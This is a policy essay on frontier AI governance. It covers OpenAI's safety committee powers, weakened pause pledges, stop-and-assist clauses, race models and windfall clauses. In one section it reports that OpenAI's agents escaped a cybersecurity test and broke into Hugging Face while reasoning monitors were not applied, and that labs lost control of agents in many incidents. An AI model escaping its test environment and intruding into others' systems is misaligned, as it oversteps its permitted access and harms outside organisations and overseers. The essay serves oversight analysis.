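Among leading developers' founding documents, OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General has the most detailed rules on who can stop a dangerous step. On safety and security issues, members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), like directors, may consider only the mission. The company also had to give the SSC a contractual "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so managers can't override a halt by showing that the model passed its tests.

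If the SSC does nothing, OpenAI can go ahead with an action that the committee only has the power to halt, but not with one that needs its approval. The contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which actions need approval. Not For Private Gain adds that OpenAI has never explained publicly what it counts as a safety or security matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to customers. It says the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" suggests that the SSC doesn't approve every step.

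The SSC also has access to less information than Hastings-Woodhouse's board would. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and receives the information the directors regularly get, plus any other safety information they receive. The agreement does not give him an express right to question staff or inspect a system himself. If managers did not tell the directors about a problem, he might not hear of it either.

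Kolter's 2026 testimony is the best public evidence of how the SSC uses its powers. Besides the two formal requests for a delay, he described many occasions when the SSC delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. These informal delays suggest that the committee examines models regularly.

The agreement sets no level of acceptable risk, so managers and the SSC could disagree about whether a model is ready. When he joined the SSC, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He was encouraged that the other members took the issue seriously, but they could still conclude from the same evidence that a release was safe enough.

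### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was not releasing a model at the time. The approval right might have prevented it if it covered such tests.

According to Not For Private Gain, people at OpenAI had at least two opportunities to stop its cybersecurity tests. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, two days before the attack began. Its automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these tests.

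Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC had any say in the restart or in the decision to run the tests without those monitors. OpenAI has said only that the SSC will oversee the investigation. The committee's role before the attack matters more, because it can't prevent problems it learns about only afterwards.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules might not have prevented the attack either. Her plan would have allowed the staff who saw the warning signs in June to halt the tests, but they didn't think it necessary. A vote before restarting would have helped only if OpenAI had treated the server crash as a safety incident rather than a technical fault. A charter could define an incident by events that need little interpretation, such as any connection to a system the test wasn't supposed to reach. The board would then have to vote on resuming even if the staff thought the event was harmless.

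The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* of 16 November calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The Foundation, which oversees OpenAI, is also a defendant, so it may have to answer for the failure too. IBTimes UK reports that the state also alleges OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80. If that is true, it matters a great deal which number the SSC knew. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified.

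### Changing the rules as the danger grows

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in several steps. An early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety rules, stated that compliance might require research breakthroughs to show that a model was safe. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic took this to mean that it would pause if its models advanced faster than that evidence. The version she reviewed in 2025 let the company lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

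That exception would have applied for much of 2026, when the leading companies were often only weeks apart. There is a reasonable argument for it, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic has also slowed down without being required to. It delayed the main training phase of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A voluntary pause can make a model as safe as a compulsory one of the same length, but the company alone decides whether to begin it and when to end it.

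OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's High and Critical ratings. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the SSC oversees the process. But the framework did not specify the safeguards for a model rated Critical, the more dangerous level, as the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. *Not For Private Gain* notes that OpenAI intended to update the framework before any model reached that level, and had committed to stopping further development of a model that did.

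On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. By then it had restarted its largest planned training run but had not updated the framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it proposed requiring structured safety documents before any such run continued, and was still working on rules to make this standard practice. The April 2025 version of the framework appears to have been the latest one available in late November.

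OpenAI did slow down in the meantime. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept many tasks involving Astra on hold until they met stricter security rules. Its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. Safeguards that engineers design for an actual model may also work better than ones they wrote 16 months earlier. But a company that sets the standard when the model is nearly finished already knows how much it would lose if the model failed to meet it.

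The rules with legal force are narrower. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, and violations can bring penalties in California. *Not For Private Gain* objects that it applies mainly to models that outsiders can use and lacks the commitment to stop development at the Critical level. OpenAI replies that the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. A test like the one in July would therefore fall mostly under rules that the company can change on its own.

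Rules also need people to apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

A charter could make such rules harder to weaken by requiring the safety board to approve any change that loosens one before it takes effect. Changes that made a rule stricter could take effect immediately. If a model reached a level for which no written safeguards existed, work on it would stop until the board approved some.

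## Promising to stop competing and help another project

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It made this promise because it worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Helping such a project differs from pausing alone, which may hand the lead to a less careful rival.

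### The three conditions

The other project must be value-aligned, but OpenAI did not say whose values count. A military project serving one country would presumably not qualify. Anthropic would qualify by its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity, which is very close to OpenAI's. OpenAI's leaders could still point to some difference in values with almost any competitor.

The project must also be safety-conscious, but the Charter doesn't say how safety-conscious. A relative standard would only require a rival to be about as careful as OpenAI, while an absolute one might rule out every project. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems, although it considers OpenAI's Hugging Face incident arguably the most serious.

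Finally, the project must be close to AGI, and closer than OpenAI. The Charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, but doesn't name anyone to estimate that chance. It is also unclear whether "success" means building AGI or building it safely.

OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". It could stop competing by closing the company, or by only ending the training of new frontier models while still selling old ones. Its assistance could range from lending a few safety researchers to handing over every chip. The rival would have to agree to the terms, and it might not want the help.

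### Why a race makes developers less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave a mathematical argument for promises of this kind. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

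A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. No team gains from a further change when the two effects are equal, which gives

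*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety. A higher *μ* means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead *Δ* over the second team: *s* = *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* = 1:

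| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

A promise to stop and assist could reduce the risk by removing a team, although this matters much less in a crowded race. If enmity is at its maximum of 1 and teams have no information about capabilities, the risk falls only from 80% to 75% when one of five teams leaves, whereas the race ends when one of two leaves. Help also widens the leader's lead. With the same enmity but known capabilities, increasing the lead from 0.1 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 10% to 40%. Finally, a team that would be content to see a careful rival succeed has low enmity from the start.

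More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The direction of the main results is more believable than the percentages, which shouldn't be read as forecasts. The model has one finish line and one winner, but in 2026 the lead changed every few weeks and several companies sold competing systems. Real developers can also lose customers after an accident, so they have a commercial reason to be careful that isn't in the model.

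The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a rival's victory can be less bad for a player than losing control of its own AI. Depending on the conditions, both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. OpenAI's promise is relevant to the last case because the follower would have to stop. In the model, the sprint ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but cutting off its chips doesn't end it.

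### Two laboratories that both expect to win

Suppose that laboratories A and B have both adopted OpenAI's clause, and that "success" means being first to build AGI within two years. A estimates that it has a 55% chance of success and B has a 30% chance, while B estimates the reverse. Each puts the other's chance below one half, so neither has to stop competing.

Their estimates of their own chances add up to 110%, so at least one laboratory is overconfident. Both could be sincere, because each knows its own unreleased results and can only guess at the other's. OpenAI could easily be in this position. According to Not For Private Gain, Altman said in an interview that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

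An outside judge with confidential access to both laboratories might conclude that A has a 60% chance of being first and B 25%. B would then have to stop, provided that A met the other two conditions. But a judge who averaged the estimates would give each laboratory 42.5%, and both would continue. If two laboratories are exactly level, neither can have a better-than-even chance of being first. The trigger therefore tends to fail in the closest races, which are the most dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities.

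A and B agree that there is an 85% chance that one of them will succeed within two years, so this combined chance would be a better trigger. The clause could apply once the judge put it above 50%, and the judge would then only have to decide which laboratory was behind. The laboratories could agree beforehand to merge their projects or draw lots if they were tied.

The judge would have to be independent of both sides. METR, a research group that tests AI models, is an obvious candidate and says it takes no money from AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, but a laboratory ordered to stop competing and help Anthropic would raise the same objection.

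A published measure would leave less to judgment. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released years of the company's internal figures for log-perplexity. This is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours for its proposed limits, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

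A and B could agree that when one of them gets its score down to 0.70, the other must stop if its own score is at least 0.03 higher. If A scored 0.70 and B scored 0.74, B would have to stop even if it still believed it would win. If B scored 0.72, it could continue.

However, the measure could pick the wrong laboratory. It covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning from text, and misses gains from teaching a model to reason. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they came almost three years apart. The test text is OpenAI's own internal code, which may favour OpenAI's models. Microsoft AI still measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got 0.819, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*.

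Publishing scores without a promise to stop could increase the risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is always lowest when nobody knows how capable anyone is, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

### What remains of OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit the promise. Instead, Altman writes that he expects periods when the company will have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI could do this without giving up its own project, and Altman names no event that would start such a period.

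The clause is still in the Charter, which the memorandum with California requires the PBC to publish. According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements also require the PBC to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. That gives the promise more weight than an old web page, but adopting principles is a much vaguer duty than stopping work on a certain date.

In September 2026 the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment in its first annual report and to describe its preparations for carrying it out. No public answer had appeared by early December. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI doesn't mention the commitment and favours many successful companies over a single winner. That preference is hard to reconcile with putting its resources behind one rival.

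OpenAI would also give up far more by keeping the promise today than it would have in 2018, when it was a nonprofit without a major product. Its investors now expect it to keep competing.

### Slowing down together

In the collective version of the promise, every leading developer would slow down, so none would have to abandon its project or admit to being behind. In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested either a government-led project or a joint agreement to limit the growth of AI capabilities, as Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare* recounts. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers pause together whenever a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities.

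In the race model, such a pact could benefit every team. Take two teams with *μ* = 1, full enmity and no information. Without a pact, each would choose a safety level of 0.5. If both chose 1, each would still win half the time, but the winner would never cause a disaster, so the expected value of the race to each team would double from 0.25 to 0.5. The pact needs inspectors, however, because a team can gain by cheating. If one team secretly lowered its safety level to about 0.82, it would win 67% of the time and raise its expected value to 0.54, despite an 18% risk of disaster whenever it won.

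The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He proposed that evaluators first work permanently inside each company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and after that, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states.

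Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company computers and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026). The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it. Altman promised the same access at OpenAI. Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Trump rejected a slowdown. China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold China back, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

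The evaluators matter because outsiders can't see what a pact would limit. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. By December both companies had let evaluators in, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that the evaluators' access fell short of an employee's, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

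On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by six weeks. The delay may last longer if the company's security and alignment work isn't ready by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models and barred each newly trained model from research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

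Six weeks is a real sacrifice when a leading model typically stays on top for about seven. But it is one company's decision, and no other company has promised to match it. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Pachocki's proposal for common limits came closest to a pact, but according to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, it doesn't specify which milestone would let developers go further or who would verify it.

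### Antitrust law and the danger of a single project

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts treat some agreements, including those made only to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pact to slow AI development could fall into the stricter category, where a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. A pact to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk but might not slow anyone down. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Admitting evaluators raises fewer problems, since a company can do that alone.

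OpenAI's promise might violate antitrust law too. A company can normally decide on its own to leave a market, but OpenAI would negotiate its exit with the rival it meant to help. A court could see this as two competitors dividing a market, which is also automatically illegal. A full merger would need approval from competition authorities. Amodei has asked for government mediation or antitrust waivers, and drafters of a stop-and-assist clause would be wise to make their agreement conditional on something similar.

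Antitrust law protects against a real danger. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because established companies could afford the new rules and newcomers could not. A limit that applied only above the current frontier would partly answer this objection, since newcomers could still catch up. Even so, any antitrust exemption should cover training and safety but not discussions of prices or customers.

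Merging projects would concentrate power even more. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, but in their model any safe AI is a success, whatever its owner does with it and however that affects the public. Giving the leading project OpenAI's researchers and chips could also break the Charter's promise to avoid undue concentrations of power.

Drafters could reduce the conflict by defining assistance narrowly. The helper might supply safety researchers and computing power for tests but keep its own model weights, so it could resume competing if the leader broke its commitments. Drafters could also specify that a project counts as value-aligned only if it has directors its founders can't dismiss and gives the helper inspection rights. A rival far enough ahead might refuse all these terms, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether to help without them or keep competing.

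## Pledging extreme profits in advance through a windfall clause

A windfall clause is a firm's binding promise to give away part of any profits that are extreme relative to the world economy. Developers have less reason to cut corners in a race if they expect to share in a rival's success, and the clause could give them that expectation without requiring anyone to leave the race.

Bostrom suggested the idea in *Superintelligence* as one way to apply his common good principle. Shareholders would receive a firm's profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and the rest would go to all of humanity. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed this into a detailed proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (2020), at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, with OpenAI among their funders. They set the threshold for a windfall at roughly 1% of gross world product, the total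 annual output of the world economy, in annual profits. In a shorter 2019 version with the same title, they want the pledge in force before any firm has a serious prospect of earning that much.

### Why the promise is cheapest early

Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning so much from AI that it would owe $488 billion every year from 2060 onward. Discounting future payments by 10% a year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost of the pledge in 2019 at about $649 million. After adjusting for inflation, that is about 60% more than the drug maker Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

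The cost rises steeply as the windfall gets closer and more likely. By the same method, a firm with a 10% chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in five years, would face a cost of about $288 billion, more than 400 times as much.

Firms can also agree more easily while they don't know which of them will win. If five firms have equal chances, each is four times as likely to see a rival pay as to have to pay. Once one firm is clearly ahead, it has the most to lose by signing and the most money to spend on lobbying against any compulsory alternative.

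### The schedule and its six criteria

O'Keefe and colleagues give an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets:

| Part of annual profits, as a share of GWP | Share the firm gives away |
|---|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

"Profits" here means income before tax. A firm with profits equal to 2% of GWP would give none of the first 0.1%, 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. That adds up to 0.209% of GWP, or about a tenth of its profits.

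Their other example is a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect GWP to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion.

The windfall clause's payment schedule is designed to meet six criteria, including the following three. Outsiders should be able to see easily what a firm owes (transparency). The thresholds should move with the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity), because a profit that looks enormous now might be ordinary in 2060. Payments should be large enough to help with problems such as mass unemployment (adequacy).

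Firms should also owe small amounts before they reach a windfall (pre-windfall commitment). These payments let everyone test the system while little money is at stake, and would make it harder for a firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. A firm that earns more should always keep more (incentive alignment). Under the schedule, each extra $1 billion of profit just above 1% of GWP costs the firm $200 million, so it still gains $800 million. Finally, a firm that signs should be able to invest enough to keep up with rivals that haven't signed (competitiveness).

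### What firms would owe in 2026

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast world output of $123.6 trillion for 2026, Bursa's *Advanced and large emerging economies to dominate world economy rankings in 2026* (2026) reports. That total is probably still close, because Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF's forecast of real growth for 2026 was still 3.1% a year later. At that level of output, a firm begins to owe something when its profits pass $123.6 billion, and reaches the 20% rate at $1.236 trillion.

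In 2018 the oil company Saudi Aramco was the only firm above the lower threshold, and Apple's profits were about 0.06% of GWP. Apple has since crossed that threshold, with pre-tax profits of about $133 billion in the year to September 2025. The chip maker Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Its pre-tax profit was about 64% of revenue in the year to January 2025. Four such quarters at the same margin would produce about $298 billion in pre-tax profit. This is an estimate, but Nvidia would pass the threshold at any margin above 27%.

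| Firm | Annual pre-tax profit | Amount owed | Share of profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI laboratory with $300 billion of revenue and equal costs | $0 | $0 | – |
| Apple, year to September 2025 | $133 billion | $0.09 billion | 0.07% |
| Nvidia, estimate at its autumn 2026 rate | $298 billion | $1.7 billion | 0.6% |
| Firm at 1% of GWP | $1.24 trillion | $11 billion | 0.9% |
| Firm at 2% of GWP | $2.47 trillion | $258 billion | 10% |
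| Firm at 20% of GWP | $24.7 trillion | $8.4 trillion | 34% |

The laboratory in the first row is imaginary, but its position is realistic for a fast-growing developer. It sells $300 billion of AI services a year and spends all the revenue on rented computing power, wages and research. With no profit, it would owe nothing under the clause, even if it had the most capable system in the world and a large part of the world's chips. If it bought its chips instead of renting them, its accountants would spread the cost over several years, so it might show a profit sooner.

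Much of the laboratory's spending would become profit for its suppliers, so a clause that only AI laboratories had signed could fail to cover the company that earned the windfall.

O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that a firm would move quickly from owing nothing to paying the 20% rate. Its profits would have to grow tenfold relative to GWP. But Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, and a firm whose profits doubled every year would achieve that growth in less than four years. It would have little time to get used to paying small amounts before it owed very large ones.

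### Whether directors may lawfully sign

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, lets directors promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, even though doing so looks like a breach of their duty to the company and its shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, courts there usually defer to directors who make an informed decision in which they have no personal interest.

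Delaware courts also require donations to be reasonable, and use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. Under the schedule, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP would already give slightly more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors sign it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at only $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them. That would have been absurd pay for 2005, but the options were probably reasonable when Facebook granted them, because nobody knew what they would be worth.

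The company can then more easily justify a low expected cost by the benefits it receives, such as better relations with employees and less risk of hostile regulation. Modern American courts had not struck down any company's donation in the few cases that reached them. In the only Delaware case on how large a gift may be, the two sides disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was worth 7% of the company's net income or at least 15%. The court approved the gift without deciding which figure was right.

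Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue, so a challenge would probably come too late if the windfall took decades to arrive. The recipients could hold the firm to its promise under contract law, and American courts often enforce pledges to charity even when the donor gets nothing in return.

This argument was stronger in 2020 than it is for a leading developer in 2026. If the firm has a serious chance of a windfall within a few years, the expected cost is no longer small, and the directors would have to show much larger benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic could also rely on their status as public benefit corporations.

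### Three bodies to distribute the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients. One, a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to find the projects that improved people's lives most per dollar. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own country. An outside party could have a contractual right to sue managers who neglected the fund's purpose.

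A Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. If a firm earned 2% of gross world product in 2026, it would owe $258 billion, or about $32 for each of the world's 8 billion people. The trust could pay this out or invest it for later generations. It might also offer to buy the firm or its assets, which would return some of the money to the firm's investors.

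An AI for Good Fund would pay specialist teams to apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, in areas such as health, the environment and infrastructure. Governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives could sit on its oversight board.

The Wellbeing Fund would probably do the most good per dollar. The charity evaluator GiveWell rates some health programmes, including malaria prevention, as more cost-effective than giving people cash. But a few experts would choose who received the money, whereas the trust's equal payments would leave that choice to the beneficiaries and be much easier to check. The AI for Good Fund has a built-in conflict of interest, because the firm that pays into it might also sell the fund AI services or deduct donated services from what the firm owes.

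### When firms would join

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which firms take fewer precautions the more they dislike the idea of a rival winning (their enmity, *e*). The new variables are the share of the prize that the winner has pledged, *τ*, and a "donation enmity", written here as *d*. At *d* = 0 a firm values the donations as much as its own profits, and at *d* = 1 it considers them as bad as a disaster.

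The clause reduces the value of the prize to the winner from 1 to 1 − *τd*. It also reduces the enmity that drives the race from *e* to

*e* × (1 − *τ*) / (1 − *τd*).

Winning and losing become more alike, so firms take more precautions. Take two firms that know each other's capabilities once the race has begun, with *e* = 0.5, *d* = 0.2 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. The formulas give these results:

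| Share of the prize pledged | Risk of disaster | Expected value to each firm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| One tenth | 21% | 0.59 |
| Half | 13% | 0.67 |
| All | 0% | 0.80 |

Each firm does best when both pledge everything, because the extra safety is worth more than the lost profits. This holds only if the firms think well enough of the causes that would receive the money. If their donation enmity is above about 0.42, they would prefer no clause to one that gave away the whole prize.

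Bova and colleagues found that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk without a clause is 45%, and pledging everything is worthwhile as long as donation enmity is no more than about 0.67. This limit is higher than the enmity between the firms, so a firm would sign even if it would rather see a rival win than give its own winnings to the causes the clause funds.

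They also considered a clause that firms negotiate after learning who is ahead. Suppose that without a clause the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% risk of disaster if it wins. With *d* = 0.2, a pledge of about 65% would be enough to make complete safety its best choice. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.4 to about 0.87. But a leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe anyway gains nothing by signing, so a firm with a decisive lead would be the hardest to persuade.

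Bova and colleagues conclude that an early pledge is credible because firms would rarely want to abandon it during the race. They don't show that the winner would pay afterwards, but assume that something forces it to. Once its AI has succeeded, the winner would be better off keeping the money unless it valued the donations as highly as its profits.

The model's largest benefits also depend on much larger pledges than O'Keefe and colleagues propose. Under their schedule, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP gives away about a tenth of them, which lowers the risk in the table by only two percentage points. The clause may still be worth having to share income, but the model gives little reason to expect that schedule to make a race much safer.

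### How a firm might avoid paying

The simplest way to avoid paying would be to move profits into another company. To prevent this, the clause could cover the parent and all its subsidiaries and add their profits together. If the firm sold its AI system to a company that hadn't signed, the clause would still apply to the profit from the sale. Paying the profits out as dividends wouldn't work well either, because a firm can't legally pay dividends out of money it owes to others.

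Reinvestment is harder to deal with, because a firm can spend most of its income on chips and research for years and grow more powerful without showing a large profit. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want to punish sensible investment, but they leave the accounting rules for later. They think basing payments on the firm's stock market value instead is promising, since shareholders would object if managers pushed that value down. A firm could then owe money in a year when it had no profit, though it might be able to pay in shares.

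Investors might also prefer rivals that hadn't signed, which would put the most public-spirited firms at a disadvantage. Firms could address this by giving new investors shares that are exempt from the clause. But if a start-up sold 20% of itself in each of five funding rounds, the clause would cover only about a third of its shares, so an exemption generous enough to reassure investors could remove most of the clause's benefit.

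Even a well-written clause depends on a court that can enforce it. A firm that owed hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause would be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It could outspend its opponents, bribe or threaten officials, or use its AI to find gaps in the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the recipients' legal fees, and giving the recipients any AI system that would help the firm in court. These measures would help against a firm that still obeyed judges, but a firm able to ignore a judgment could also refuse to hand over the AI. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no contract could solve this problem.

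### Taxes and control

Governments could tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes can have more democratic legitimacy and might be harder to evade. Their main objection is that a national tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it, while money from a windfall clause could go anywhere. They would let a fair global tax replace the clause, with an independent body judging whether a particular tax qualified. But they doubt governments would agree on such a tax.

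The clause can't override a tax, but it might make one less likely. O'Keefe and colleagues list a lower risk of heavy taxation among the benefits of signing. If a government decided not to tax away a third of a company's profits because the company had promised to give away a tenth, the public of that country could end up with less.

A windfall clause also distributes some of the firm's income without giving anyone else a say in what its AI does. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of control open. If the firm paid in shares, they would make those shares nonvoting. In 2026 a firm with profits of 20% of GWP would give away $8.4 trillion a year and keep about $16.3 trillion before tax, roughly half of American output. It alone could also decide which models to train and whom to serve. The clause may help people who lose their jobs to AI, but it does little to prevent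 a single organization from dominating politics or the economy.

### Whether any firm has signed

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. *Windfall Clause*, a May 2025 overview on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, lists research, talks and criticism of the proposal but no signatories. The closest thing to such a promise at a leading developer was OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which ended with the company's 2025 restructuring.

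O'Keefe and colleagues expected firms to become less willing to sign as a windfall became more likely. That may explain why the leading developers are reluctant in 2026, but they didn't sign in 2020 either, when the promise would have cost them very little. Some may have feared being the only firm bound. Bova and colleagues propose a clause that takes effect only after every competitor has signed, so a firm could sign first without putting itself at a disadvantage. But if one competitor refused, none of the others would be bound, and in 2026 the competitors include Chinese as well as American developers.

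## Sharing gains through profit caps, foundation stakes and wide ownership

A windfall clause shares a firm's profits by contract. A developer can also share them through ownership, by limiting what investors may earn or giving stock to a charity, a government or the public. OpenAI first tried a limit on investors' returns, then a charitable stake.

### From a profit cap to a stake

OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise more money than donors would give. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the nonprofit parent. OpenAI planned lower limits for later investors, who took less risk. According to press reports in 2023, the limits would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025.

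The cap would also give investors who had reached it less reason to push for a risky release, because they would gain nothing from further growth.

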